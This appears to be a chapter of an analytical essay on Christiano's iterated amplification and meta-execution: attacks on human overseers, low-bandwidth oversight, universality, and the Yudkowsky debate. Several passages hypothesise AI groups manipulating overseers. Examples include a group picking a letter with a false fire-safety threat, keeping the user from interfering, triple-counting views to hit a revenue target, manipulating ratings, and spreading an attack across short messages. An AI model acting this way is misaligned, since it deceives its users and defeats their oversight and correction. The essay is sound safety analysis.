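### The broken intuition

The splitting has to stop somewhere. Some questions take twenty seconds to ask and get an immediate answer that the person cannot explain. Most of these answers may be right, but some may be very unreliable. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture, which might make someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could arrange for an important decision to depend on that question.

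Nobody can look inside an intuition, so the group can only guard against a bad one indirectly. It can put the question to many copies, varying the details at random, and compare their reactions to a range of similar questions. It can also have members inspect the question through pointers, looking for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here. Finally, it can treat each reaction as evidence of limited weight. If a thought experiment makes members feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a substantial reason to think so, but other reasons can outweigh it.

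Random variation works when the trouble is in the wording. If members' answers about whether to pay a kidnapper change with the victim's name, the group knows to discount them. But if every version makes every member panic, the answers will agree and look trustworthy, just as the three clerks did. Christiano admits that variation doesn't catch cases where the intuition itself is the weakness. If no other check finds anything wrong either, he says, it isn't clear on what grounds we are calling it a vulnerability.

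That answer is more persuasive for arguments than for intuitions. Other members can go back over the steps of an argument, but a member who simply feels that paying is right has no steps to show them. Someone also has to decide how little weight to give her feeling, and may have only another intuition to go on.

### A measure of complexity

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tries to replace the separate examples with one general argument.

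Suppose questions can be ranked by complexity. Some are too simple to split further, and the hope is that these are all simpler than the simplest attack on one member. The members could then split a question as complex as that attack into pieces that are each simpler than it, and no member would meet an attack. The simplest attack on the group would therefore have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds of this grouping, no attack would be simple enough for anyone to find.

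Christiano lists five things that the argument needs:

1. A procedure for splitting questions.
2. A suitable definition of complexity.
3. A reason to think that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones.
4. A reason to think that every question below k⁰ is safe.
5. A reason to think that the group is corrigible as long as all its members are.

Meta-execution provides the procedure, at least in outline. The last item remains an open problem, since a group can behave badly even if each member behaves well. The rest of Christiano's argument concerns items 2 to 4.

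To define complexity, he imagines that somebody asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters 5% of the time, ask about an event in his own life 2% of the time, and 15% of the time divide all questions into branches and flip coins to choose among them. The other 80% of the time he would do something else. (These add up to 102%, but they are only illustrations.) More exactly, he picks at random among all the ways he might choose a question, leaving out any that are actively evil. The probability that this process produces a question Q is µ(Q), and its complexity is

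k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. "What time is it?" would score low, and a particular string of 200 random letters would score very high.

By this definition, an attack with a complexity of k bits takes about 2ᵏ random draws to find, so each extra bit doubles the work. Christiano wants every round of amplification to multiply the work of finding an attack. Making the pieces "strictly simpler" is therefore not quite enough, because a round achieves very little if they are simpler by only a thousandth of a bit.

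An attacker might draw questions at random from his own distribution, η. Christiano defines the complexity of η as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q. Informally, this measures how many questions one would have to draw from the ordinary distribution, µ, to get one of the attacker's.

### Where the five bits come from

Christiano also specifies that half the time, the random process picks a question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. This makes subquestions more probable.

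Take a subquestion Q′, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that can lead to it. Suppose that each of them has N subquestions. The process reaches Q′ by way of Q₁ if it uses this strategy (probability ½), picks Q₁ (probability µ(Q₁)), and then picks Q′ from the N subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up all the routes gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because the other strategies might produce Q′ as well.

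Let Q be the question that somebody actually asked. Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), which the bound guarantees whenever Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′. If N is 16, that share is 1/32. Someone who saw only Q′ would then have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q, and would need at least log₂ 32 = 5 more bits to identify Q. So the member who writes the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information on the original. One of the five arises because the process uses this strategy only half the time, and the other four because it must choose among 16 subquestions.

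Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", which could come up when someone asks whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If 1,024 equally likely questions lead to this subquestion, it leaves out ten bits and is more than five bits simpler than the original question. If only one question leads to it, the bound allows it to be almost five bits more complex than the original.

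The derivation holds given the definition, but it assumes that members will leave out this much at every split, down to k⁰. In the example of the tenant and her dog, Ruth asked Tara, "Which dogs does (the rule [orange]) allow?" Thousands of disputes could produce that question. If Ruth had asked whether the rule allows the beagle that a tenant at 12 Mill Lane bought in March, Tara could have guessed the original question at once. Experimenters could test the assumption by showing people subquestions from real cases and measuring how often they guess the original question.

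Christiano thinks the situation is somewhat better than the bound implies. Some subquestions are simple enough to come up often through the other strategies. And if the original question comes from a varied source, more questions could have led to each subquestion.

Christiano wrote of his definition, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use", and expected that someone could do better. One reason for doubt is that he builds µ partly out of subquestions, so subquestions will tend to come out as probable whether or not they are harmless. He thought an important missing ingredient was a way of splitting questions in which every small set of subquestions connects to many different questions, a property called small-set expansion. He invited others to take up the analysis.

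### How simple is safe?

Item 4 is a claim about people. Christiano asks how many random questions it would take to find an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who has been warned about every danger anyone can think of.

Christiano estimates that a tester who produces one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten testers produce two million. At that rate, ten testers need 50 years to get through 100 million questions. But he suspects that with a little deliberate effort they would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by drawing questions at random. A 10-fold improvement would cut the 50 years to five, and a 1,000-fold improvement would cut it to less than three weeks. The testers could also generate many questions at a time and try only the suspicious ones on a person.

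He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful judge, so he felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin. The lower number is based on a test that is feasible but only proposed, while the upper one is a guess. The gap between them is about 73 bits. To make attacks that much harder to find, a group would need about 73 rounds if each round doubled the difficulty, or 15 if each added five bits.

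Christiano's estimate leaves out a practical problem with the search, which is that someone has to notice when an attack succeeds. A tester who receives a threat will probably report it, but one who accepts a persuasive falsehood thinks he has learned something. To catch the second case, the experimenters would need questions whose answers they already know, or judges who have not seen the same text.

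### The low-bandwidth overseer

William Saunders, in an explanation of Christiano's approach, distinguishes two kinds of judge. A *high-bandwidth overseer*, the kind many readers had pictured, spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much of it as she can. The system may only ever show a *low-bandwidth overseer* inputs from a small finite set. This limit applies to both the question she receives and her helpers' replies. She can pass on anything else by pointer without seeing it.

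A finite set is something that people can search for attacks in advance. (They could even record her response to every input in a table and do without her, which raises the question of how intelligent such a group could be.)

The restriction should also stop an attack from spreading. In a high-bandwidth group, a corrupted member can write a long, persuasive message to his parent, who can pass it on to hers. A larger group has more members who might start this process. In a low-bandwidth group, the system would refuse to deliver any message outside the allowed set. If that set contains no attacks, a corrupted member can still lie to his parent but cannot corrupt her. Other copies asked the same question may then expose the lie.

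Saunders treats Christiano's numbers as sizes for this set and translates the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into more familiar terms. He says it corresponds to 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades, which is right if one counts whole pixels, and to any phrase of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is also right. He gives 5 to 20 letters for lowercase strings, but the upper figure should be 21.

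Saunders's remaining conversion, 10 to 38 words of typical English, looks wrong. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so there are far fewer likely ten-word messages than possible ones, and counting the likely ones requires the average information per word. A set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to 26.6 bits and a set of 10³⁰ to 99.7 bits, so Saunders's figures imply about 2.62 bits per word. *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* gives Claude Shannon's early estimate as 11.82 bits per word. Dividing that by 4.5 letters, the average length of an English word, gives 2.62 bits per letter, so Saunders seems to have mistaken a count of letters for a count of words.

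The same paper converts a later estimate, from a model that predicts each word from the two before it, to 7.74 bits per word. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) puts the best language models of the time at about 4.55 bits per word on one large collection of text.

| Bits per word | Basis | Words for 10⁸ inputs | Words for 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.82 | How common each word is, ignoring context | 2 | 8 |
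| 7.74 | The two preceding words | 3 | 13 |
| 4.55 | A strong language model of 2018 | 6 | 22 |
| 2.62 | Implied by Saunders's figures | 10 | 38 |

Even the 4.55 is generous for messages this short, because a model needs some context to predict well. The set Christiano felt safe with therefore probably allows messages of two to six ordinary words, rather than ten.

This greatly affects what a member can read. In the tenant's case, Tara opened a message that read, "Small pets are caged animals and dogs under ten kilograms." At 4.55 bits per word, those ten words carry about 46 bits, enough to distinguish some 50 trillion messages, which is about half a million times too many for a set of 10⁸. The group would have had to split the definition between her and other members. But a long message can be acceptable if it is always the same. Ruth's opening question about what an agent in state [red]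 should output has 13 words, but every run begins with it, so it carries almost no information.

The limit also has to cover everything a member sees while she works. If each message comes from a safe set of 10⁸ possible messages and she reads four, she could see any of 10³² combinations, more than the number that worried Christiano. An attacker could spread an argument over four harmless-looking messages. Follow-up questions to the same copy increase this risk. A designer could make the messages smaller or replace the member after one or two of them, but either change would require the group to split its work into even smaller pieces.

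One of Saunders's readers suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth group designs the low-bandwidth judge and then hands over to her. Saunders thought this might reduce exposure to attacks. A high-bandwidth group of 10²⁰ members might be almost certain to encounter an attack, while a group of 10¹⁵ might avoid them and still be large enough to produce a good design. Another reader pointed out that if the smaller group were corrupted, it could put an attack in the design and so expose the people who had to check it.

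## Can every hard question be broken into pieces this small?

Christiano's case for security assumes that members can keep splitting a question until every piece is simple enough to be safe. Wei Dai, who questioned the proposal at length in forum discussions with Christiano, used translation as an example of how this might fail.

A bilingual reader translates the French sentence "Elle a posé un lapin à l'avocat" at once as "She stood the lawyer up." Someone who looks up each word separately could end up with "She put a rabbit to the avocado", because *avocat* means both lawyer and avocado, and *poser un lapin* is an idiom for failing to turn up. The bilingual reader could explain the idiom, but she couldn't explain most of what she does. She writes "a lovely little old house" and never "an old little lovely house", probably without knowing any rule for the order. Christiano describes the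 general case as a person who has learned a task from many examples of inputs and correct outputs, but may have no access to what she learned except by doing the task. If no member of the group sees the whole sentence, the group can't use her skill.

### Human transistors

Dai asked how such a group could match the best machine translators, even if its members were better translators than the machines. The only way he knew was for the members to carry out the machine's calculations, each doing the work of one tiny component, like a "human transistor". The group would then translate well without using anything its members knew about French, even what the words mean.

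Christiano thought the members could do something more sensible. Some would work out what the French means, and others would find English with the same meaning. They might interpret a phrase by asking whether it is likely to be an idiom, whether a rule of grammar could have produced it, and where similar phrases occur in a database. They might test an interpretation by asking for its most surprising consequences, which should rule out the rabbit and the avocado.

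Questions like these can be very short and still draw on what a person knows. In one of Christiano's examples, a member has to list facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and answers that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. This takes common sense, but she can do it without knowing what the fact is for.

Dai wanted to see a real sentence worked through, and chose one for its subtle ambiguity. Its twenty words describe "some of the undisciplined children in his class", who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. In Christiano's procedure, a member considers every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, she asks others for the most plausible meanings of each part, then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. The others cut their parts in the same way until they reach single words.

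Christiano noted that the whole tree grows exponentially. For a twenty-word sentence, working through it without reusing answers takes 3¹⁹ questions about meaning, or about 1.2 billion, but nearly all of them are repeats. The sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words, and there are only 1,330 ways to cut one of those stretches in two. A group that saved its answers, much as Ought suggests saving decisions, could finish with a reasonable amount of work.

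It is less clear whether the group would do this well. Christiano sketched how it would reach one meaning, but he was not sure it could find the other meaning Dai had in mind, that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. The members might first have to search a very large database for that usage, or look through similar meanings that a speaker could have confused with the obvious one.

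The procedure also replaces a translator's skill with a linguist's. Dai pointed out that machine learning could already produce good translators but, as far as he knew, not yet a system that could rebuild the ability to translate from linguistics. A group might in principle gain an ability, but only through another one that is harder for a machine to learn. Christiano agreed that this limits iterated amplification in general.

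Mistakes are harder to correct too. When a customer sends back a bad translation made by a neural network, the training procedure can calculate how much each connection contributed to the error and adjust them all. Saunders suggested that the group could do something similar by starting from the correct answer, asking how each reply below it would have to change to produce that answer, and repeating the process further down. Dai replied with a case in which the group uses two large trees of questions to weigh two meanings of an ambiguous sentence and chooses the wrong one. Any of many small judgements could be responsible. A programmer repairing translation software can notice which intermediate result sounds wrong, but she relies on the same feel for the language that the group has given up.

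### Losing the skill and borrowing it back

Christiano responds to the translation problem by splitting questions anyway and accepting that the group will lose some abilities. Its translations will get worse with each round of amplification, and eventually it may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the resulting judge "impoverished" because she can respond only to about the billion most common questions.

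He thinks this may be acceptable if the group learns to make good use of outside expertise, such as dictionaries, collections of translated texts and human translators. The group can store what it learns in its own state, the message behind [red] in the opening question, and that state can be as large and detailed as necessary. This way, a group whose members know no French could build up a thorough knowledge of it.

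But the outside translator reads whole sentences, so an attacker can influence her through them. Christiano admits that the group would have to weigh the benefits and risks of consulting her. He claims only that this problem may now be separate from the problem of training the AI.

Dai thought the original difficulty would come back. If the group shows an outside expert large pieces of text, an attack may corrupt her and then the group will learn from her, but if it shows her only small pieces, it won't get everything she knows. For a lease written in French, I expect a group could reduce the risk of corruption by asking several translators who don't know one another. That is much harder when the expertise concerns ethics or what a user really wants, because it may be difficult to tell a corrupted adviser on those subjects from a wise one.

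Members with a shallow grasp of a language may also fail to notice that they need help. Dai observed that someone who understands a sentence only superficially often can't see that it is ambiguous. He expected the impoverished judge to take requests too literally and misread them without realising it.

Dai also worried about competitors. A rival who let members read whole sentences would keep the benefit of their skill, so he concluded that a system trained using members who see only small pieces could be safe or match the best systems, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only particular training methods, above all reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He regarded copying human experts as a separate problem, because every source of expertise has its own dangers.

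Dai then raised the problem of creative insight. Someone may think about a problem for years until a solution suddenly occurs to him, and he can't say how he searched for it. Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too, by carrying out a similar search. He thought the hard part was searching that intensively without also finding something harmful. On this view, the group can manage without the inventor's intuition if it has enough computing power.

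Christiano's optimism came partly from an informal game. One player names a task that seems impossible to split, and the other proposes a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. But the second player only has to suggest the first few questions, while the members would have to answer all the questions that those lead to.

### A picture judged one pixel at a time

Christiano played a more concrete game in which two players try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. He took the idea from Geoffrey Irving, who was working on debate, a scheme in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. One player might claim that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first has to support the claim with a simpler one, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background.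 The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, and then the judge may look at that pixel.

After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a group could classify pictures by following the same steps in reverse, from pixels up to lines, ears and cats.

The amount of work this takes seems manageable. Suppose a picture has a million pixels and every claim rests on ten simpler ones. The judge in the game follows one line of argument and reaches a pixel after six steps. A group that had to check the whole tree would answer about 1.1 million questions, well within a budget of 10⁹ operations.

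The larger difficulty is knowing which claims to check. Both players could see the whole picture, so they could see the ears directly. A group whose members see single pixels would have to find the ears by trying many possible lines, shapes and animals. The game is therefore evidence that people who see almost nothing of a picture can check a claim about it, but much weaker evidence that they could come up with the claim. Even the checking is imprecise, because one stray pixel can't refute a claim that two lines "roughly" separate an ear from the background.

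### A core for reasoning

A lookup table of recorded responses could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, so Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a group of such tables could do a task should also doubt that a group of such overseers could do it. A table with 10⁸ entries of 100 characters each would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Simple tables can do a lot when there are enough of them. Suppose a member can only take two statements and reply "no" if both are true and "yes" otherwise. Her table has four rows. Engineers call this operation NAND, and they can build any digital circuit out of it. But an engineer decides how to connect the parts of a circuit, while in meta-execution the members have to decide for themselves what to ask next.

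A limited reasoner is *universal* if enough copies of it, suitably arranged, can reach any level of reasoning. The procedure works only if the impoverished judge is still universal. Christiano allows that even a universal group would fail at some tasks for lack of knowledge, including tasks that individual people can do. The group would have to be able to learn what it lacked.

If the impoverished judge is universal, her answers to simple questions form what Christiano calls a "core" for reasoning. One could write the answers in a table, consult it enough times, and get arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. He points out that some core must exist if people are universal, since it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. That set is finite but far too large to write down or test. Finding a small core would probably require a better understanding of intelligence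 than anyone has.

Christiano considers this a natural problem for researchers interested in the philosophical side of AI, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects a core to contain something closer to the method people use to work out which theory of decision-making is correct, for example, than the answer itself. It might include ways to look for counterexamples to a theory.

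Christiano thinks that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would make amplification much easier to analyse, and might make it easier to verify that a trained system behaves as it should.

Saunders thought that low-bandwidth oversight changes the nature of the project. One attraction of the original idea was that an AI would learn how to reason, including common sense, from people. If each person saw only a small part of the question, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from the result. This made him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

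Dai asked why anyone who could write such explicit instructions would not program a computer to follow them. Christiano gave two reasons. First, the instructions might describe a correct procedure that is far too slow to run, and amplification could train a fast system to approximate it. Second, people who answer small questions can express much more than a programmer can write by hand. He considered the first reason more important, although it would apply equally to a group with no people in it.

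### Better informed than any simpler program

Christiano later tried to define more precisely what a universal group would have to achieve. A question-answering system has *ascription universality* if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation, whatever beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation. Since no fixed system could be better informed than every program, he compares each program C with a version of the system, A[C], that may be somewhat more powerful than C.

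For example, suppose C searches for a program that labels photographs correctly and then applies it to a new photograph. The program may detect a curve typical of dogs, so one could say that C believes the photograph shows a dog. An observer has good reason to take this belief seriously, because the program has been right so often before. Suppose the group puts the chance of a dog at 40%, while C's belief amounts to 95%. If an observer who learned both numbers would trust C's, the group has failed. To succeed, the group must understand whatever C has detected well enough that the observer would trust the group's number even after learning C's.

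Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the group's and E₂ for those ascribed to C. For any bounded quantity X, the definition then implies roughly that

E[X | E₁[X] ≈ x and E₂[X] ≈ y] ≈ x.

This matters for supervision because C might be planning to trick the group. If the group is better informed than C in this sense, the observer has no reason to expect the trick to succeed.

The definition runs into the translation problem again. An observer who speaks French knows things about a French sentence that a group of restricted members would miss, so from her point of view the group is not universal. Christiano therefore suggests judging the group from an impoverished point of view as well. Dai asked why anybody should trust that point of view over their own. Christiano replied by imagining you were convinced that, if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn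 out well. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would see coming, but he thought you should be fairly happy overall.

That is hard to accept if you do know chemistry and can see the disaster coming. Christiano called the awkwardness a sign that the definition was deficient, and he expected to replace it. He also doubted that a group of unrestricted people would be universal, because complicated inputs would probably make some of them behave badly. He had in mind a set of inputs small enough for people to handle reasonably but rich enough for universality, though nobody has shown that such a set exists.

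### From no calculus to general relativity

In a comment on Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it asked what a group could do if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below, with ten levels in total. Christiano guessed that such a group could do something "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

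The tree has one person at the top and ten times as many on each level below, down to a billion at the bottom, which makes 1,111,111,111 people. Each works for a day, so together they do about three million years of work. If 5,000 people had worked full time on mathematics and physics for the roughly 250 years between the invention of calculus and Einstein's theory, they would have done 1.25 million years of work, less than half as much.

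Another reader, Vaniver, noted that copies in different branches of the tree might waste time proving the same lemma thousands of times. Even so, a shortage of labour is probably not the main problem.

cousin_it thought the problem was that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus, let alone the mathematics that comes after it. He asked Christiano to describe how people at different levels would typically spend their days, but Christiano did not answer in that thread.

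Richard Kennaway, a third reader, objected that the copies would give the same answer Hugh would have reached alone, only faster. That answer would still be impressive if Hugh had three million years to reach it. But a man who lived that long could use in the second million years everything he had learned in the first. Each copy starts with what Hugh knew on the first morning, has until the evening, and can learn only what fits into the messages he reads.

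Pointers would help with part of this. A member who has a rule of calculus in front of her can apply it to an expression without being fluent in calculus. It is harder to see who would suggest that gravity might be a matter of geometry, since that seems to require understanding a good deal about both. Christiano had earlier called a similar task, writing a textbook on relativity in one-day shifts, a hard problem, and he offers his guess without explaining how the group would solve it.

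The guess also assumes members who can read and think for a whole day. The secure version of meta-execution limits them to messages of a few words. If replacing each day's work took 1,000 small operations, the tree would need about 1.1 trillion operations, over a thousand times the budget of 10⁹ that Christiano used as an example. Some of a day's work might also be impossible to replace with small operations.

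### Christiano's later doubt

Yudkowsky's general complaint in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* was that he could see no single consistent version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. He thought Christiano's replies answered part of an objection but made other difficulties worse. The estimate about general relativity fits this complaint, because it relies on members who each work for a day, while the argument for security relies on members who see very little. Christiano called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate.

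In the note he later added to his essay on security amplification, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note, and there is no explanation in the available sources.

The translation problem could be part of the explanation. If the group needs outside experts who read whole texts, something other than meta-execution has to protect those experts. In his discussion of ascription universality, Christiano also wrote that restricting what people see might not be enough for security, because a team can behave badly on unusual inputs even when each member is sheltered from them.

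## Does a group of well-behaved members behave well as a whole?

A group whose members are all safe from attack can still work against its user. Christiano gives a two-step example. A member who wants to help asks a colleague, "What does the user want?" and gets back a pointer to a description of the user's values. She then asks another colleague, "What behavior is best according to those values?" A conscientious assistant might ask either question, but together they make the group maximise whatever the description contains, including its mistakes.

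Suppose the tenant with the beagle comes back for help with a letter to her landlord about damp. The first colleague writes that she wants the damp gone soon and the rent kept low. It doesn't occur to him to add that she wouldn't want to lie. The second colleague receives this description as [green] and looks for the letter that best fits it. Of the 1,000 letters the group could write, one threatens to report the landlord for a fire-safety offence he never committed. It would probably work quickly, so it scores highest on the description, although the tenant would be appalled. A group that considers ten letters at random has a 1% chance of coming across this one, while a group that considers all 1,000 will choose it every time. The more thorough group does worse because it is more likely to find a letter that fits the description but goes against what the tenant wants.

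The mistake is also hard to correct. A corrigible assistant would stop and listen if the tenant objected, but nothing in [green] gives the group a reason to do so, and letting her rewrite the letter would lower its score. A capable enough group might conclude that the best behaviour includes keeping the tenant from interfering, and the member who reported this would have answered the question accurately.

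Pointers make such accidents easier, because a member can look for the best letter according to [green] without opening [green] or knowing that it describes a person.

### A safer way to split the request

The first member could have asked her colleagues three other questions, with [blue] standing for the tenant's own message:

1. "What does the sender of [blue] ask for, and what does she leave open?"
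2. "What would an honest letter that does what [blue] asks look like?"
3. "Is there anything in (the draft [gold]) that the sender of [blue] might object to, or want to decide herself?"

The group would then return a draft and perhaps a question, such as whether the tenant also wants to ask for a lower rent. Every member can go back to what she wrote, nobody treats a summary of her values as final, and she decides what to send.

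The wording alone doesn't make this safe. If the group wrote 1,000 drafts and kept the one the tenant was most likely to approve, it might well pick one that hides its faults from her. The safer version works because nobody searches very hard for the highest-scoring letter, so it may miss a better one.

Christiano accepts that members need more than good sense to avoid the problem, because they have to know which kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores best on some measure) make a group incorrigible. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this. But he mainly expects it to go well because he expects researchers to understand incorrigibility better, so this part of his case depends on a theory he did not yet have.

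A group can also lose sight of its purpose without anyone describing the user's values. In an example from zhukeepa, the forum user who explained Christiano's views in 2018, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know how views relate to revenue, reaches the target by counting every view three times.

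### Ideas that are good at spreading

Christiano also worries about what members pick up from one another. They pass on methods, assumptions and turns of phrase along with their answers, and whatever they pass on most often becomes common, whether or not it is useful. Suppose each holder of one idea passes it to 1.1 new members on average, and each holder of another passes it to 0.9. After fifty rounds, the first idea has about 117 new holders for every original one, and the second has almost disappeared. Advice such as "tell everyone you consult about this" would spread in such a group even if it were wrong. Christiano fears that some of these patterns could come to act like powerful agents, steering events towards particular outcomes and resisting correction.

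In a later discussion of HCH, one commenter compared such patterns to attractors, the states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into copying it exactly would be a poor attractor, because a single copying error could break it. A successful pattern has to survive errors, so members' ordinary habits must restore it when it gets garbled. The commenter expected the strongest patterns to look like exaggerated versions of normal human nature. Caution might be an example. A nervous member asks for a second check, the equally nervous checker asks for a third, and soon the group uses its whole budget on checking.

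Christiano thinks reliability and security amplification can probably handle this problem, since both can be applied to groups as well as to single members. But he also found the problem complicated and confusing, and said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it. He also suggests having extra copies read the records of other members' work, so that the group can remove any member who is going wrong. This would roughly double the computing power needed. He expects a deliberate defence to use computing power more efficiently than a pattern that arises by accident, which would keep the defence ahead as the group grows. That is plausible for patterns an inspector would recognise as harmful, but less convincing for an idea that appeals to everyone, because the inspectors are copies of the people who spread it.

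### The Chinese Room

Yudkowsky doubted that the group would share its members' good intentions at all. He wrote his objections in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, published them that May with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky starts from the premise, which he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made entirely of well-meaning parts can still do harm. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker shut in a room follows a huge set of instructions for handling Chinese characters. The man gives sensible written replies to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer following the same instructions wouldn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man cannot. If so, what is true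 of the man, including his good intentions, need not be true of the room. If the room's replies include a restaurant order, the man's taste in food doesn't affect it, because he doesn't know that he is ordering.

Christiano had told Yudkowsky about a group of people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and had the impression that Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

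Yudkowsky's main argument is that a person's good intentions can guide only what she understands. When a group understands something that its members don't, it isn't obvious how their intentions could influence the group's use of it. As a test, he asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. Acceleration helps to explain second derivatives, but he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone to use it. Each copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. If the copies reach the invention by carrying out steps that mean nothing to them, each is like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Letting them depart from the steps wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't understand the technique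 can't tell whether the group is using it for good or evil, and so doesn't know when to depart.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the group has no outside measure of success. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model for amplification. AlphaGo can search further ahead, learn from what it finds and search again, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Yudkowsky imagined a different Go program that can judge its moves only by its own estimates. Running it for longer may improve its play for a while, but if the improvement stops, repeating the process won't help. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as he likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

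### Does Christiano's reply work?

Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks a system becomes misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures inside it. He plans to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

This is a good answer to the Chinese Room as Searle described it. The room's goals come from its instructions, which the person inside did not write. In meta-execution, the members work out the steps themselves, each trying to help. If none of their steps starts a harmful search and no harmful idea spreads among them, it is hard to see where a harmful goal would come from. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the group may lack its members' good intentions, but this does not mean it has bad ones.

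It is a weaker answer to the test about Hessian-free optimization. Suppose a member is asked which change to some numbers would reduce an error fastest. The question looks the same whether the network is learning to design vaccines or poisons, so she cannot tell whether it is part of a harmful search. In Yudkowsky's own example, the group ends up running a clever search for whatever its members approve of most. By default, he would expect that search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned members can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether intellectual work can be divided without such optimization. He proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments to settle the question.

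Telling each member what her work is for would be one remedy, but it conflicts with Christiano's security argument, which requires each subquestion to hide part of the question it came from. Hiding part of the question helps protect her from attacks, but it can also keep her from noticing that someone is misusing her work. Pointers help a little, because she can leave the purpose hidden behind the pointer [black] and ask a colleague whether her result serves [black] or could damage it. That would probably catch the threat in the letter to the landlord, but with Hessian-free optimization, the colleague would have to judge a technique that nobody in the group understands.

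In a comment that July, Yudkowsky went further, arguing that if you could inspect each small step for properties that add up to an intelligent and corrigible whole, you would already have solved alignment and could use the same knowledge to build the AI directly. He compared this to building an aeroplane, which people do by learning aerodynamics, not by combining birds into larger and larger platforms until the result can carry passengers. He also doubted that the steps people can put into words contain everything that makes people intelligent. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it is missing something, and "learn an intuition for Go by playing" is not a step that anyone can easily inspect.

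Christiano conceded much of this. He agreed that any safe approach to amplification could probably also produce a safe, though very expensive, AI without amplification, and called this "a great reason to think that amplification will be hard". His best guess was that this accounted for half of their disagreement, and that the other half was about whether training could ever guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

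Despite this concession, meta-execution could still be useful, because a fast system could learn from a safe but slow procedure. But the concession means that dividing the work can't avoid the central difficulty of alignment. Whoever writes the rules for the members still has to know which combinations of harmless steps are harmful.

### The subordinate who does all the work

All of this assumes that the group divides its questions. Rafael Harth, the reader who worried about follow-up questions in strong HCH, feared that the person in charge would instead leave the thinking to one capable helper. This concern arises as soon as she can return to a copy she has already consulted, even without pointers.

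In iterated amplification, a person explicitly divides a question only at the top. Everything below happens inside a trained model, and the reason to believe that the model works by dividing questions is that it learned to imitate a group that did. If the person at the top stops dividing questions, that reason disappears at every level. The process becomes one model supervising the next, with the supervisor allowed to think for longer. Harth granted that this might work too. But it would need a new safety argument, because the existing one relies on dividing questions into small pieces.

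He ended by asking whether he had missed something, and the question seems to have gone unanswered. His own remedy, an instruction not to do this, is hard to define because some follow-up questions are useful. In the lease example, Ruth got the right answer only by going back to Sam. A fixed limit, such as three questions to any one copy, would have allowed her to do that while ruling out the long conversations Harth feared. But the limit would also give up part of what strong HCH was meant to provide, so the trade-off Harth described between security and capability would remain.

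Christiano had described a related danger in a March 2017 post. If the same model learns from a person's ratings and advises her on them, it can reach a stable state in which it manipulates her ratings and those ratings reward the manipulation. To prevent this, she would sometimes have to judge without the model's help, or with help from an older version of it.

### Bugs in the division

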